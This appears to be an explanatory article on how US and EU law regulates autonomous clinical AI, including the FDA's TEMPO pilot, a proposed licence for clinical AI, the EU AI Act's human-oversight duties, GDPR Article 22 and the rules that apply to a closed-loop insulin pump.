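
Some generative AI products can already reach patients without FDA authorisation. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a selected company may offer its device to patients in a new Medicare payment programme while the FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation. In return, the company collects data on how patients do and is expected to apply for authorisation later. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas, covering conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

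The pilot does not give devices general permission to act without clinician review. They must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not present a potential for serious risk. An automated insulin pump would be unlikely to meet the second condition, because a wrong dose can kill.

The first participant in the FDA's digital health device pilot was Dexcom's Glucose Health Program, which offers monitoring and tailored guidance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA selects 1st digital health device pilot participant*. Limbic's service is closer to acting alone. Its AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Limbic says that clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment. But the sessions take place between the clinician's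 contacts with the patient, so the clinician may learn what the agent said only afterwards, and may not be alerted if a patient hints at suicide and the agent misses it.

The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, depending on the device. That is the least convincing part of the pilot. Patients who use an unauthorised device so that the government can learn whether it works should know that they are doing so, and telling them takes little effort.

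In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, but UpDoc advertises language models in a product that the agency cleared in 2025. Both statements could be true if the FDA doesn't count a model that handles the conversation but doesn't influence the dose.

### A licence for software

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose to license autonomous clinical AI in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which JAMA published online in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree in public about whether doctors should keep reviewing AI's decisions, so their agreement on this is notable. Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

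1. The AI takes the three-part examination for American doctors and any relevant specialist examinations. It has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, much as a new doctor does, and clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
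4. The licence expires after a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the system using fees from developers. States would have to accept its certification but would keep control of matters such as supervision and scope of practice.

The supervised period is the strongest part of the proposal, because it tests the AI on the clinic's own patients. The examinations are weaker evidence, since written questions supply relevant facts that real patients often leave out. The proposal would also have to deal with updates, because a company can change its model much more suddenly than a doctor changes. A licence should apply to a particular version, with a change control plan for minor updates and a new supervised period for major ones.

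Licensing would suit software that chooses among many tasks, but it adds little for an insulin pump, whose algorithm works without the knowledge that a licensing examination tests.

The discussion paper deliberately leaves open whether the FDA could adopt its ideas under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that the monitoring may need new powers. The lawyers writing for Mondaq think the approach would "almost certainly" require Congress to change the law. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators.

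The FDA can clearly regulate software intended for treatment, but its permission to sell a device doesn't authorise the device to practise medicine. Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law", and state law determines who that is. Even if the FDA cleared a prescribing system, a pharmacist might still have to refuse its prescriptions. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that would recognise AI as a prescriber, would require both FDA authorisation and a state law that lets the system prescribe.

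### Human oversight in EU law

The EU puts closed-loop systems in Class III, its highest risk class for medical devices. Rule 22 of the Medical Device Regulation assigns this class to treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care, and lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. An independent body must assess a Class III device before it is sold. The Johner Institute calls part of the result "absurd" because a literal reading would also put many dialysis machines and ventilators in Class III.

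The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI. A medical device is high-risk if it contains AI that serves as a safety component, or is itself an AI system, and an independent body has to assess it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
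- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each decision. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so dose limits, alarms and a stop control could largely satisfy the article for a pump. Organisations that use high-risk AI must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty would apply to a hospital but not to a patient at home, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The Act therefore requires nobody to train that patient, even though she is the person best placed to stop the pump. Device law does require instructions that she can follow.

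These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Devices already on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law under which most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

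Some treatment algorithms may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their output and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A defibrillator that counts fast heartbeats probably falls outside the Act, while a pump that learns its user's insulin needs may fall inside it. The distinction makes some sense because fixed rules are easier to test, but a badly chosen fixed rule can also harm patients, so devices that rely on fixed rules need oversight just as much.

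*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic papers and collected 261 problems but only 113 recommendations. The most common problems were overlaps between the device rules and the AI Act, and the lack of agreed technical standards for AI devices. Some companies use FDA guidance to get through the European process. The review counts problems raised in academic papers, so it can't show which ones harm patients.

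### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, a company may use health data for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

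Consent doesn't end the patient's rights. She can still ask for a person to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

It is unclear how this applies to a closed loop. A single extra twentieth of a unit of insulin hardly has a significant effect, but a whole night of dosing can. The sensible reading is to treat automated dosing as one continuing decision. The patient would give explicit consent at the start, and could later ask someone to review the pattern of doses and change the settings, since contesting a single past dose would not help her.

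A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a clinician signs it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose doctors approve every recommendation without reviewing it may be making automated decisions.

### What doctors' organisations want

In 2025, the World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, adopted a statement that supports keeping a "physician in the loop" who has final authority over clinical decisions. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support clinicians' judgement, not replace it, which is consistent with its objection to the later phases of Utah's pilot.

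The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist people. Its chief executive insists on keeping physicians "in the loop", but its policies are more flexible. For instance, its 2019 policy on developers' liability suggests that the AMA does not oppose all autonomous systems.

These organisations presumably use "in the loop" to mean that a doctor should choose the treatment and remain able to change it. If they meant that a doctor must approve each decision, they would have to oppose defibrillators, which their own members implant. They should define the slogan explicitly, because regulators can't use it as it stands to distinguish an insulin pump from software that starts a new drug.

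### One insulin pump under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to a pump like Control-IQ+, which a clinician prescribes and which adjusts insulin by itself.

| Rules | What they require for the pump |
| --- | --- |
| FDA device law | Class II: evidence that it is equivalent to a device already on sale, plus conditions for its type |
| US state law | A licensed clinician's prescription |
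| EU device law | Class III: an independent body assesses the design and the clinical evidence |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | If the algorithm counts as AI, a design that lets people understand, override and stop it |
| GDPR Article 22 | If the dosing counts as a significant automated decision, normally explicit consent and access to a person who can intervene |

None of these rules requires a clinician to approve a dose. The EU's written rules are stricter, since they place the pump in a higher class and add duties about oversight and data. European patients are not necessarily safer, because a higher class mainly means closer examination of the pump before sale, and many faults appear later.

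The rules would differ more if the maker replaced the pump's fixed algorithm with one that keeps learning from each patient. In the United States, the maker would probably need a new clearance or a change control plan that covers the learning, and the FDA's closed-loop guidance would help it little. In the EU, the algorithm would almost certainly count as AI. The AI Act lets a system keep changing without a new assessment if the maker described those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them, so the two regimes are close on this point. Neither regime has clear standards for judging a pump that lets a language model choose the dose.
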